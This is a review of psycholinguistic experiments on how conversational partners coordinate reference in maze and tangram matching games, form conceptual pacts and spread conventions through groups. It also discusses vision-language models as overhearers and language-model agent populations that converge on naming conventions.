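On this measure, the 8-year-olds matched their partners as closely as the 12-year-olds did, and about as closely as the students had. Like the students, the children rarely negotiated explicitly. They did so in about 3 per cent of their descriptions, mostly after something had gone wrong. One 10-year-old announced that "we'll take it from top to bottom this time".

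Children who changed scheme were slightly more likely to adopt one their partner was already using (54 per cent) than to move with their partner to a new one (46 per cent). Clark reports that 70 per cent of adults who changed moved as a pair. The share of children who moved with their partner did not rise between the ages of 8 and 12, so the difference may not mean that children copy where adults innovate together.

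Two children who both talk about rows will match on the ranking measure even if they number the rows in opposite directions. In one pair of 8-year-olds, A reported being in the first row, on the fourth box. "Oh, so you're down there?" said B, apparently taking the first row to be the bottom one. B then reported being in the fifth row, apparently counting from the top. B had copied the form of A's description but used one numbering to listen and another to speak, which output/input co-ordination rules out. Clark could detect this only because the computer had logged where both markers were. B later settled on counting from the top, and the children never discussed it.

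Other 8-year-olds accepted descriptions that could have given them almost no information. One child's whole description was "I'm over at the right one", and the partner replied, "found it".

In a separate task on paper, with five pairs at each age, Clark counted how often listeners accepted a vague description without asking a question. When the description could have meant more than two places, the 8-year-olds accepted it 77 per cent of the time, the 10-year-olds 61 per cent and the 12-year-olds 31 per cent. With so few children, this decline was not statistically significant, and when a description could have meant exactly two places, the oldest group accepted it as readily as the youngest. Vague descriptions often did no harm. The 8-year-olds still found 54 of their 80 targets, compared with 63 and 64 for the older groups. Clark suggests that the children may have shared classroom habits,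 such as always starting from the top left, that filled in what the descriptions left out.

Clark suspected that the youngest pairs were often agreeing on expressions without fully understanding each other, but could not find an objective way to distinguish agreement from understanding in the maze game. Garrod had supervised this work, and in a 1993 article he and Clark examined what players did after failing to understand a description. According to Pickering and Garrod's summary of the results, 7-year-olds kept using their partner's scheme even when they should have tried another. Older children and adults were twice as likely to introduce a new scheme when they had not understood their partner's last description.

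Pickering and Garrod take this to mean that the pull towards matching is automatic and that young children cannot yet resist it. Another possibility is that the children did not realise there had been a misunderstanding, and so had no reason to change schemes, however weak the pull. Clark concluded from earlier research that young children often fail to notice that a message is inadequate, or notice but do nothing unless an adult prompts them. The two explanations could both be true, and the difference in how often players switched is consistent with either. But a player who only ever reused the partner's last scheme would keep reusing it after it had failed, so the older players must have relied on more than output/input co-ordination.

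## Matching abstract figures: why descriptions get shorter

Maze players could build their descriptions from familiar words such as "row" and "corner". In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) gave people 12 tangrams, which are harder to name. Each is a black silhouette that combines the same seven geometric pieces in a different way. Some look a little like people, but none has an accepted name.

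Eight pairs of Stanford undergraduates took part, with the two students in each pair sitting at tables separated by an opaque screen. One student, the director, had 12 figures laid out in two rows of six. The other, the matcher, had the same figures in a random order and had to rearrange them to match the director's. They could talk as much as they liked. After each round, the experimenters pointed out any mismatches and shuffled both sets. Each pair completed six rounds in about 25 minutes, with an error rate of only 2 per cent.

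In the first round, directors used an average of 41 words and 3.7 turns per figure. By the sixth they needed 8 words and about one turn. The steepest fall in words came between the first two rounds. One director described the same figure like this:

| Round | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" |
| 2 | "the person ice skating that has two arms?" |
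| 3 | "the person ice skating, with two arms" |
| 4 to 6 | "the ice skater" |

This director was unusual in needing only one turn each time. Other labels developed less directly. One figure was first described as an angel flying away, with two arms, then as just the "flying one" in round 3, and finally as "the angel".

In the first round, speakers described 42 per cent of figures by both a resemblance and some geometry, such as a candle with a diamond for its top. By the last round, 77 per cent of references used the resemblance alone. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs think this is because two people can agree on one idea more easily than on a list of parts.

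Process of elimination accounts for some of the shortening, since the last figure in a round hardly needs describing. In round 1, descriptions got 4.6 words shorter with each position in the array. In round 6 they got only 0.4 words shorter, although the choice was narrowing just as fast, so Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs conclude that elimination is not the main cause. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because round 6 descriptions averaged 8 words and couldn't have lost 4.6 at every step. But the loss per position also fell as a share of the average description, from about 11 per cent to 5. Elimination also can't explain why descriptions got shorter from one round to the next, since every round began with all 12 figures.

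Practice alone doesn't seem to explain the shortening either. In earlier experiments by Krauss and Weinheimer, people who described things repeatedly to a tape recorder shortened their descriptions less than people with a listener who could respond.

### Presenting, accepting and repairing

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that the speaker and listener make a reference together, an early version of the idea that Clark and others later called grounding. They reject what they call the literary model of reference, in which the speaker picks a phrase that identifies the thing, as a writer would for a distant reader, and the listener's reactions play no part.

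The director presents a description. The matcher can accept it by saying "okay" or by letting the director move on. If it isn't good enough, one of them changes it, and they repeat the process with the new version until both are satisfied.

Two of the three ways to change a description are repair and expansion. Speakers can repair their own wording, as when a director says "to the left" and corrects it to "to the right". Either partner can expand the description. When one director mentioned "the rabbit" and the matcher answered only with a drawn-out "uh", the director added that it was asleep, with its ears and head pointing down. The two then accepted the expanded description.

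The matcher, whose job is only to find the figure, can also replace the director's description with a new one. One director described a figure as a person carrying something like an upside-down hat. The matcher asked whether this was the guy "pointing to the left again", and the director agreed and used the matcher's phrase in the next round.

The table shows how often some of these exchanges occurred, as a percentage of figures placed.

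| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matcher accepts the first description straight away | 18 | 55 | 84 |
| Matcher asks for more detail | 36 | 12 | 3 |
| Matcher suggests a detail and asks for confirmation | 37 | 12 | 2 |
| Matcher offers a different description | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| The pair keep talking after an acceptance | 35 | 12 | 5 |

So directors saved words partly because their phrases got shorter and partly because they no longer had to answer questions about them.

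Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain the pattern by a principle of least collaborative effort, by which partners try to minimize their combined work. Directors sometimes began with a description they already doubted, whereas a speaker who cared only about saving their own effort would look for the shortest phrase that picked out the figure. This makes sense if the matcher can help finish the description, because a rough start may take the pair less effort than a long silence while the director thinks. Similarly, a matcher who asks "Putting a shoe on?" does more work than one who asks "What?", but gives the director a better idea of what is missing.

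But the principle is hard to test precisely because Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs don't say how many words take as much effort as an extra turn. When one exchange has fewer turns and another has fewer words, we can't tell from the principle alone which the partners should prefer.

### Which words disappear

Eight pairs are enough to show that descriptions get shorter, but too few to show much about how. Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, analysed 83 pairs who matched the same 12 tangrams over text chat. The program highlighted one figure at a time for the director, the matcher clicked on a figure, and both then saw whether it was the right one. Each figure came up once per round for six rounds.

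The descriptions got shorter again, and the share of matchers who sent at least one message fell from 75 per cent in the first round to 4 per cent in the last. Between those rounds, directors cut their use of pronouns by 94 per cent, conjunctions by 93 per cent and words like "the" and "a" by 91 per cent, but nouns by only 59 per cent.

Hawkins and colleagues tested whether directors shorten their descriptions as in telegraphic shorthand, by dropping small grammatical words first. They measured how many grammatical links separated the words a director dropped from one round to the next. The average was 2.77 links, whereas it was never below 2.90 when they simulated dropping words at random and never below 3.03 when they simulated dropping the small grammatical words first. The differences are small, but they suggest that directors tended to drop whole phrases, such as "with two arms" from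 the description of the ice skater.

Hedges such as "sort of" tend to go as well, Galati and Brennan (2010) note, once the listener has accepted or modified the description.

Words that set a figure apart from the others were more likely to last. Hawkins and colleagues took the most distinctive word in each first description, meaning the one the director had used for the fewest figures. That word appeared in the final label 24 to 31 per cent of the time, depending on how they broke ties, compared with 2.5 to 6.6 per cent for a word picked at random from the same description. But some labels first appeared in later rounds, such as one pair's "portrait" in round 3. Different pairs also settled on different labels for the same figure and mostly kept them.

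Directors shortened a description more if the matcher had chosen correctly the last time that figure came up. Their descriptions didn't get longer in general after a mistake, so they seem to have been responding to evidence about the particular figure. This fits the collaborative account well. It is less clear that the matchers' messages mattered. In the first round, matchers chose wrongly 20 per cent of the time when they had sent a message and 23 per cent when they hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They may have saved their questions for the hardest figures, which would hide any benefit. But the program also showed both players the answer after every choice, so they could learn what a label meant without discussing it.

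### Keeping a name that is no longer needed

A loafer is easier to name than a tangram, but people still have to choose between "shoe" and "loafer". Brennan and Clark (1996), in *Conceptual pacts and lexical choice in conversation*, studied that choice in three matching experiments with pictures of everyday objects. When the set contained several shoes, directors had to say which one they meant, and "the loafer" identified it. Later, the loafer was the only shoe left, so "the shoe" would have been enough.

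Speakers often kept the more specific name even when "the shoe" would have been enough, which suggests that they considered more than the pictures in front of them. They were more likely to keep it if they had used it several times, and more likely with the same partner than with a new one.

Brennan and Clark explain this by conceptual pacts. When the matcher accepts "the loafer", the two have agreed to treat the object as a loafer for now, and a sudden change to "the shoe" might make the matcher wonder whether the director means something else. A newcomer has made no such agreement. Hawkins and colleagues count both the persistence of names and their attachment to a particular partner among the established findings about repeated reference. For the second they cite Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), among others, who studied what happens to tangram labels when the matcher changes. (How a label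 spreads through a whole group is a further question.)

However, the effect of repetition is weak evidence for pacts, because a name that someone has just used four times is also easier to remember. Memory may also explain the effect of changing partners, though that effect looks like better evidence for pacts.

### Does the speaker track what the partner knows?

Horton and Gerrig (2005), in *The impact of memory demands on audience design during language production*, argue that seeing a partner reminds speakers of what they have talked about together, so they need no special record of what they share with each person. If Alex often talks about birds with Oliver and never with Ned, seeing Oliver will bring back the names they used for birds, but seeing Ned won't. Alex will then talk to each appropriately without working out what either knows.

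They tested this with 24 groups of three students. In each group, a director described picture cards to one matcher for four rounds and then to another matcher for four. The important cards showed four birds, four dogs, four fish and four frogs. In half the groups, each matcher got complete categories, such as all the birds and dogs for one and all the fish and frogs for the other. In the other half, each matcher got two animals of each kind. Finally, the director did one round with each matcher using all 16 cards, eight of which were new to that matcher.

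Both arrangements gave the director the same number of familiar and unfamiliar cards, but they differed in how easy it was to remember who had seen what. It is easier to remember that a matcher had the birds than that she had the shaggy dog but not the one with the collar. As Horton and Gerrig predicted, directors adapted their descriptions to the matcher's experience more clearly when the categories had been kept apart.

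So memory limits how well people adapt to a partner. They may still keep track of what the partner knows, since a director would have to remember that knowledge to use it. The experiment is stronger evidence against a dependable, separate store of shared experiences than against pacts.

Metzing and Brennan studied listeners instead, in *When conceptual pacts are broken* (2003). A speaker working with the experimenters first settled on names for some objects with each listener. Then either that speaker or a new one asked for an object, using the old name or a different one. Listeners took longer to respond to a different name when it came from the original speaker than when it came from the new one, as one would expect if the original speaker had broken an agreement. Listeners responded to the old name about equally fast with either speaker, so part of what they had learned was not tied to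 the partner.

Horton and Gerrig's approach can also account for the slower responses. The original speaker may remind the listener of the old name, which then interferes with the new one. A better test would need a partner who reminds the director of a name but has never learned it, such as someone who sat beside the director through the earlier rounds wearing headphones. If partners act only as memory cues, the director should be inclined to use the short name with this person, whereas a director who keeps track of what people have heard should give a full description.

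### Hearing every word without taking part

In Schober and Clark (1989), people who overheard a whole conversation understood it less well than the person addressed, which suggests that a conversation is more than a series of descriptions. The overhearers listened to the matchers' conversations and tried to arrange the same figures, but could not speak. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) summarise the results in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*. The matchers were nearly perfect. Overhearers who listened from the beginning got about 80 per cent right in round 1 and about 90 per cent by round 4. Those who started listening in round 3 got only 68 to 73 per cent, even when they could stop and restart the recording.

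The late starters had trouble because they had missed the long descriptions that gave the short labels their meaning. The other overhearers had heard everything, but they were still at a disadvantage because the director and matcher stopped talking about a figure once the matcher had understood it, even if the overhearer had not. An overhearer who was still looking for "the ice skater" could not ask about its arms.

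Wang and colleagues gave the overhearer's task to seven vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input. They used previously unpublished recordings from 2001, in which ten pairs of students played four rounds of a matching task with pictures of dogs and four with pictures of baskets. The students made no mistakes. Each model received a written transcript of a round and an image of 13 numbered pictures, and had to list, in order, the ten that the director described. Guessing would get about 8 per cent right.

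The three large proprietary models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged between 46 and 77 per cent, depending on the pictures, the round and where they had started. The models with downloadable weights never averaged above 43 per cent. Shuffling the pictures in the image could change a model's score considerably, even when the conversation stayed the same.

Wang and colleagues found that only one of these overhearers, GPT-4o-mini, improved reliably from every starting round, and only on the baskets. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) overstates this result when it says that the overhearers failed to show any improvement over the rounds. When Gemini started from round 1, its accuracy rose by an average of 3.5 percentage points a round on the dogs and 2.6 on the baskets. Schober and Clark's overhearers gained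 about ten points over the same number of rounds, or roughly 3.3 a round, though they began much closer to a perfect score.

It is also unclear whether the models failed for the same reason as people. In follow-up tests on GPT-4o and the open model Qwen-2.5-VL-32B, Wang and colleagues supplied one object's description at a time instead of a whole transcript. This raised accuracy by 13 to 17 points, except for GPT-4o on the baskets, where the gain was small and could have been due to chance. The models still couldn't ask questions, so much of their difficulty must have come from following a long transcript. Giving GPT-4o all four transcripts at once lowered its accuracy by 14 to 26 points from round 2 onwards. Telling the models the correct answers after each round made no significant difference.

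No people acted as overhearers for the dogs and baskets, so the human results come from a different set of pictures. People in the earlier study also heard the speakers' voices, while the models had only text and could process all of it before answering.

The seven models are also old by now, and a newer one would probably be a better overhearer than any of them. In an experiment by Zeng and colleagues, pairs of agents running the later GPT-5.2 matched about 90 per cent of baskets correctly in the first round. The scores aren't directly comparable, because those matchers could ask questions and were reading another agent's descriptions.

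## Changing partners: how a group comes to share one scheme

A director who has settled on "the ice skater" with one matcher can't expect a stranger to know what it means. When Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark gave directors a new matcher after six rounds, the directors went back to long descriptions and then worked out new labels. Yet communities share words even though most of their members have never met.

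Garrod and Doherty (1994), in *Conversation, co-ordination and convention*, studied how this happens by varying who played the maze game with whom. Some players kept the same partner for nine games. Others changed partners every game within a pool of ten, so that after nine games everyone had played with everyone else. A third set also changed partners every game, but their partners did not come from a common pool. Healey (1995) summarises the results in *Communication as a Special Case of Misunderstanding*.

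| | Early games | Later games |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed pairs** | Partners matched best | Partners still matched, but different pairs used different schemes |
| **Rotating group of ten** | Partners matched less well than fixed pairs | Almost perfect agreement by the third game, on co-ordinates |
| **No common group** | Partners matched less well than fixed pairs | No improvement, and perhaps a decline |

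In their second game, a fixed pair could continue where they had stopped, while two rotating players brought habits from different partners. But rotating players soon had past partners in common. Suppose Anna plays Ben and then Cara, while Dan plays Cara and then Ben. When Anna meets Dan in the third game, they are strangers, but both have adapted to the same two people. Garrod and Doherty found that when two rotating players' schemes conflicted, the pair tended to adopt the one that both had used most in earlier games. Players with no common group were less likely to have such a scheme.

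The rotating group also agreed too quickly for every pair of members to have worked out the scheme together. Before the third game, each player had met only two of the other nine.

### Precedent and salience

Garrod and Doherty use two of Lewis's sources of matching expectations, precedent and salience, to explain the contrast. The two often conflict in a fixed pair. As players neared a goal, it stood out, and they tended to drop the current scheme and describe a route to it. Members of fixed pairs did this about twice as often as members of the rotating group. A fixed pair's precedents all come from one partner, so any departure from the scheme sets a new precedent. A player who has used co-ordinates with several people has more reason to treat one odd description as an exception.

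In a group, precedent and salience can work together, because a scheme that all of a speaker's previous partners have used is also the one that comes to mind with a new partner.

Meeting more varied descriptions may also have helped. Players in the rotating group met an average of 2.8 kinds of description before they converged, compared with 1.6 in the fixed pairs. Garrod and Doherty compare this to learning a concept, where people form a more stable idea of a category after seeing more varied examples.

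A simpler explanation is that co-ordinates may be the best scheme for anyone who has to keep explaining mazes to new people, so each player could have discovered them independently. If so, the players with no common group should have discovered them too, but Healey points out that they were not a fair comparison. Only certain key players in that set took part throughout, for five games by his count, and each of their partners had played just once before meeting them. Garrod and Doherty also had only one rotating group, so they could not show that another group would have settled on a different scheme.

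### When members of different groups meet

Healey (1997), in *Expertise or Expert-ese?*, tested the simpler explanation by mixing members of different groups. He assigned 48 students at two Edinburgh colleges to groups of eight. For five rounds, each student worked with a new partner from the same group. In the sixth, half the pairs again came from the same group, and the other half combined members of different groups. All the students had equal practice at the task and at working with strangers, so if only practice mattered, the two kinds of pair should have performed alike. Healey did not tell the students about the groups, and none reported noticing them.

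The task was a paper version of the maze game. One partner had a booklet with a box marked on each page, and the other had to mark the same box in a matching booklet. Each pair had two minutes to do as many pages as they could.

In the sixth round, pairs from the same group had to repair 21 per cent of their descriptions, by rewording them or answering questions such as "counting from the top or the bottom?". Mixed pairs had to repair 51 per cent. Mixed pairs also relied more on shapes and less on rows or co-ordinates, in proportions that did not differ significantly from those of beginners in the first round. But they completed about as many pages as the other pairs and made about as many errors. The extra repair may have been quick and effective, or two minutes may have been too short for any harm to performance to show.

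Healey concludes that each group had developed its own small dialect. He suggests that students gave words like "row" a more specific meaning each time they repaired a misunderstanding, and that these meanings spread as partners changed. When two groups met, their specialised meanings did not match, so the students went back to what any two English speakers share, such as the names of familiar shapes.

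The evidence for separate dialects is indirect. Only 11 of the 975 descriptions used co-ordinates, so Healey counted them together with rows as "abstract" descriptions. These counts don't show how groups differed in their use of "row". When comparing description types, he also treated every description as independent evidence, although descriptions from the same pair probably resemble each other. Still, practice alone does not explain why students with equal practice needed so much more repair when they met someone from another group.

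### Learning about everyone from a few partners

A person who adapts to each partner separately would have to start again with every stranger, while one who treats all partners alike could not keep a private label with a friend. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, propose a mathematical model in which people do both. In the model, a speaker has a belief about what words mean to each partner *k*, written φₖ, and a belief about how meanings are distributed across the whole population, written Θ. The population belief supplies the starting expectation for each new partner. If Dₖ is what the speaker has observed of partner *k*, Bayes' rule gives

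P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) × P(φₖ | Θ) × P(Θ).

The right side is the product of the probability of the observations if the partner uses those meanings, the probability that someone from such a population uses them, and the prior probability of such a population. The symbol ∝ means that the products still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

Here is one update with invented numbers. Anna wants to know whether people count rows from the top or the bottom. She considers two possibilities, that 80 per cent of people count from the top or that 20 per cent do, and thinks them equally likely. Ben then calls the top row "row one". Allowing for slips, Anna assumes that someone who counts from the top would call it that 90 per cent of the time, and someone who counts from the bottom 10 per cent of the time.

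| Population | Ben counts from | Before | Chance of what he said | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly top | Top | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Mostly top | Bottom | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Mostly bottom | Top | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Mostly bottom | Bottom | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The products add up to 0.50, so dividing each by 0.50 gives the last column. Anna is now 90 per cent sure that Ben counts from the top (0.72 + 0.18) and 74 per cent sure that most people do (0.72 + 0.02). She now puts the chance that a stranger counts from the top at about 64 per cent (0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2), up from 50 per cent.

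If Cara then calls the top row "row one" too, Anna becomes 89 per cent sure that most people count from the top. She now thinks there is about a 73 per cent chance that Dan, whom she has never met, will do the same. Further evidence from Ben alone could never have raised the probability for Dan above 68 per cent, because Ben is only one member of the population. This is one explanation of why fixed pairs can understand each other well without forming expectations about anyone else.

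If Cara had called the bottom row "row one" instead, Anna's expectation for Dan would have returned to 50 per cent, but she would still have been 83 per cent sure about Ben. Players in Garrod and Doherty's third set may have been in a similar position, with partners whose different histories gave them conflicting evidence.

The full model covers a whole vocabulary, with speakers weighing how informative an expression is against its length and recent observations counting for more than old ones. Hawkins and colleagues cite an experiment by Fay, Garrod and others (2010) in which groups of eight communicated by drawing. People started afresh with their first few new partners, but with later ones their first drawings came closer to those they had settled on before. The experiment had only four groups, but it shows the gradual transfer that the model predicts. As Hawkins and colleagues apply it,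 the model learns only from which object the speaker meant and which the listener chose, so it leaves out the clarification questions that are central to Healey's explanation.

### Populations of language models

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether language-model agents can form a convention without a leader. The agents played a naming game, in which they met in random pairs and tried to choose the same name. Each population had 24 agents running on the same model. The agents chose from ten letters, listed in a new random order for each agent at each interaction. Both agents in a pair gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they did not. The prompt gave each agent its last five interactions but did not mention a population or identify its partners.

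Every population settled on one letter. Those running on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so by round 15, while those running on Llama 2 took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

The populations favoured some letters over others, even when single agents did not. With only Q and M to choose from, Llama 3.1 agents first chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is consistent with no preference. After one interaction, they nearly always repeated a letter that had succeeded and switched after one that had failed. In the third interaction, an agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M 85 per cent of the time, while an agent with the same history but the letters swapped chose Q 45 per cent of the time. Differences like this gave M an advantage that grew as agents met others who already preferred it.

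Ashery and colleagues also started populations in full agreement and added committed agents that always used the other letter. In a comparable experiment with people, a committed minority had to make up about 25 per cent of the group to change the convention. For the language models, the share needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the population already used. The lowest figure was a single agent in a population of 48, in a run where agents had a shorter memory.

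Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have been reproducing research from their training data. When they showed 14 models the rules, most identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the right strategy. In their reply, Ashery and colleagues (2025) accept that such contamination is a serious problem for the field but say it does not explain their main results. Familiarity with the game could well explain why agents repeat what worked, but not why a population prefers M to Q, since the rules treat the letters alike.

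A model's built-in preferences may matter more. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a similar game with twelve smaller models, ten of which formed conventions. Six did so within 50 interactions, the earliest his test could detect. He kept records for five of these six, and in all five the agents matched on the first name in the list in each of the first twenty interactions. When he shuffled the list separately for each agent, the five models still converged on a shared name, but took 75 to 129 interactions. A standard simulation of agents with no such preferences took a median of 2,076 interactions. Bin Tareaf could estimate the committed minority needed to change a convention for seven models, and none fell within the human range of 21 to 25 per cent. However, two changed at 20 per cent, which in a population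 of 24 is only about one agent fewer than 25 per cent.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) extended the game to much larger populations. They recorded how often each model chose each of two words after every possible history, then simulated agents with those probabilities. Interaction could strengthen or reverse the preference an agent had on its own, or create one where it had none. As populations grew, one word won more often, until every population that reached agreement chose the same word. The size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

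*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that such a fixed outcome is not a norm, because running the game again could not produce a different one. Lewis's definition has a slightly different requirement, that the agents would follow another word if everyone else did. Llama 3.1 agents apparently did not meet it when Ashery and colleagues started them in full agreement on the weaker letter, because the population switched to the stronger one without any committed agents to push it.

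### Choosing a name and building a scheme

These populations solved a much easier problem than the maze players. Agents in the naming game chose from a list of every option, and they succeeded when they produced the same letter. The letter did not refer to anything, so two agents could not choose the same one but mean different things by it, as Anna and Ben do when both say "one-three". The agents also learned immediately whether they had matched, whereas maze players could use incompatible schemes for several moves without noticing.

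Agents that have agreed on M also have nothing more to work out, whereas a description scheme has several parts, including what counts as a row, where to start and which number comes first, and has to work for boxes that nobody has mentioned yet.

Finally, agents in Ashery and colleagues' game could not tell their partners apart. In terms of Hawkins and colleagues' model, they could learn about the population (Θ) but not about a particular partner (φₖ), so they could not form a conceptual pact with one partner while following a different convention with everyone else.

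## Copying or correcting: experiments that interfere with the maze dialogue

Psychologists disagree about how maze players keep understanding each other while their scheme changes. Pickering and Garrod think partners mostly copy each other without meaning to, and correct misunderstandings when copying fails. Patrick Healey, Gregory Mills and their colleagues think players keep understanding each other mainly through the corrections. To test this, Healey and Mills passed two players' messages through software that could change what each of them read.

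### Copying at every level

Pickering and Garrod's interactive alignment model extends output/input co-ordination from maze descriptions to language in general. They attribute this co-ordination to priming, an automatic effect in which hearing a word or construction makes it easier to produce soon afterwards.

Some of their best evidence concerns grammar. In an experiment by Holly Branigan and others, two people took turns describing pictures, but one of them was secretly reading from a script. The other person tended to describe the next picture using whichever construction they had just heard, either the one in "the cowboy offering the banana to the robber" or the one that mentions the robber before the banana.

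The effect was considerably stronger when both descriptions used the same verb. People also say "the sheep that's red" more often after hearing "the goat that's red" than after "the book that's red", so similarity in meaning matters too. Pickering and Garrod conclude that matching at one level spreads to others, a process they call percolation. In this way, partners who share words and constructions also come to share a situation model, or mental picture of what they are discussing. A player who hears "third row" will find it easier to say "row", to build a similar phrase, and to picture the maze as rows.

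On this account, partners need to work out what the other is thinking only when priming and simple rewording have both failed.

Robert Krauss and Jennifer Pardo doubted that priming could explain so much. In *Is alignment always the result of automatic priming?* (2004), they cite a study in which people in Boston gave more detailed directions to a stranger who mentioned being from out of town. The stranger had given no detailed directions to copy, and there was no misunderstanding to correct. Branigan accepted that partners match in words and grammar but argued in a 2004 commentary that their situation models may still differ, because a listener has to infer the speaker's model from the words. For example, a doctor and a patient can have a satisfying conversation about "chronic" back pain while understanding "chronic" differently.

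In *The Challenge of Dialogue* (2021), the opening chapter of a later book, Pickering and Garrod give partners a more active role. They compare a conversation to two people assembling furniture from pieces laid out on a rug. Both can see the pieces, move them and check how the work is going. In dialogue, this shared workspace also contains what the partners have just said, and both monitor it and steer the conversation.

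*Mechanisms of alignment* (Gandolfi, Pickering and Garrod, 2022) explains the monitoring with a recorded exchange. One speaker mentions having a class in the evening, and the other asks, "On Mondays?" On the paper's analysis, the listener expected to hear the day, noticed it was missing, and offered a guess. The first speaker compared the guess with the facts and corrected it to Wednesdays. Each partner therefore keeps track of whether they seem to agree, and comments on it. "Mhm" tells the speaker to continue, and "huh?" signals a problem. In the 2004 version, repair was a back-up for priming, whereas here the partners check all the time.

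### From "the piece sticking out" to "6,1"

In a commentary on the original model, Healey (2004), in *Dialogue in the degenerate case?*, used maze data to argue that its account of alignment is too conservative. Priming, like output/input co-ordination, favours the scheme already in use, and percolation should strengthen its lead, because the words, the grammar and the picture of the maze all support one another. But pairs tend to abandon their early schemes. Mills and Healey (2008), in *Semantic negotiation in dialogue*, give a typical sequence of descriptions, part of which reads:

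| Time | Description |
|---|---|
| Start | "The piece of the maze sticking out" |
| 10 minutes | "Leftmost square of the row on top" |
| 20 minutes | "3rd column 1st square" |
| 30 minutes | "6th row 1st column" |
| 45 minutes | "6,1" |

"The ice skater" is a shorter version of the director's first description of that tangram, but "6,1" depends on a different picture of the maze from "the piece of the maze sticking out". Garrod had described such changes as exploration, but Mills and Healey object that exploration alone does not explain why pairs keep moving in the same direction.

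They suggest one way that co-ordinates can arise without anyone having used them before. Sometimes one partner prefers horizontal lines and the other vertical ones, and the pair combine the two. The partners then have to decide how to count along each line, because their old habits may conflict. Priming could help keep both line schemes in use, but the partners still have to combine them.

Mills and Healey also describe what pairs do when an abstract scheme causes trouble. One player told the other to go to "the 1st row 2nd on the right". The partner asked "2nd?", and the player answered "on the right", only repeating part of the direction. The player then directed the partner to "the highest square on the left", a figural description. The pair did not return to rows and numbered squares until about 30 turns later, and even then they may not have been counting in the same way as before.

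According to Mills and Healey, partners match each other more when they are having difficulty. If so, a researcher who treats repetition as a sign of success could mistake a struggling pair for a well co-ordinated one. The evidence in their 2008 paper consists of excerpts, though, so it shows that this happens but not how often.

### Questions the partner never asked

To find out whether clarification requests cause changes of scheme, researchers have to control when people receive them. Mills and Healey (2006), in *Clarifying spatial descriptions*, did this with a text-chat version of the maze game. All messages passed through a server, which identified descriptions of locations by comparing them with a list drawn from 10,000 earlier maze messages. The server occasionally responded to a description with a clarification request that appeared under the partner's nickname and imitated the partner's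 spelling and typing speed.

Some questions repeated one word, such as "row?", which implies that the rest was clear. Others, such as "what?" or "huh?", asked about the whole message. The player's answer went only to the server, which replied "ok" or something similar and reconnected the pair. If the real partner started typing during this exchange, the server blocked the text and showed an error message. It also showed a few error messages at random so that the real ones would not reveal the trick.

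Twenty-one pairs of students, who already knew each other, played 12 mazes with these interruptions, and 12 more pairs played without them. The server sent 109 single-word questions and 128 general ones about locations, about 11 per pair, or roughly one per maze. When Mills and Healey explained the trick afterwards, nobody said they had noticed it.

The pairs without false questions used co-ordinates more than any other scheme. Those who received the questions relied most on concrete descriptions (shapes and paths). They moved towards lines and co-ordinates between the first four games and the last four, but more slowly than the other pairs, and had not settled on co-ordinates by the end.

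This is a large difference for so few questions. Mills and Healey also appear to have treated every description as independent evidence, as Healey did in the 1997 study of mixed groups. With only 33 pairs in the sample, a few pairs that strongly preferred one scheme could have made the result look more certain than it was.

The immediate effects were much weaker. Players answered with a new description of a location 142 times, and in 101 of them (71 per cent) they kept the scheme they had just used. In the other 41, they switched from an abstract scheme to a concrete one 27 times and from concrete to abstract 14 times. Mills and Healey take this as some support for their prediction that trouble pushes people towards concrete descriptions.

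But more of the questioned descriptions were abstract to begin with. The paper's counts imply that 89 were abstract and 53 were concrete, so players switched at similar rates, after 30 per cent of the abstract descriptions and 26 per cent of the concrete ones. The immediate answers therefore give little reason to think that a question pushes people towards shapes and paths.

Whether the question concerned one word or the whole message also made no reliable difference to the scheme used in the answer. Questions about the whole message were more disruptive in that players took an average of 5.3 turns to produce their next description of a location, compared with 3.2 after a question about one word. Each pair could receive both kinds of question, so the experiment cannot show whether one kind did more to slow the move to co-ordinates.

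Mills and Healey suggest that the questions gradually undermined players' confidence. When questioned, players who had edited their message before sending it, perhaps because they were unsure of it, gave an abstract answer 43 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for those who had not. But people may simply edit more when describing shapes and paths. Mills and Healey acknowledge that a loss of confidence would not explain why pairs normally move towards abstract schemes.

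### Making real trouble look worse

The false questions in the 2006 experiment usually had nothing to do with a real misunderstanding. A player explaining "row" to a partner who already understood it could not learn anything about how that partner counted. *Self-Repair Increases Referential Coordination* (Mills and Redeker, 2023) describes a later experiment by Healey, Mills and others (2018) in which the software waited for a player to ask a real question. If the player typed "3rd?", the software sent "what?" instead.

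This time, the pairs whose questions the software had changed used more abstract descriptions than the others, but the changes had no other clear effect on their performance. Healey and his colleagues think players took the problem more seriously and worked harder to solve it. In the same study, the researchers also replaced words like "okay" with "umm" to test whether weaker signs of understanding had an effect, but found no significant one.

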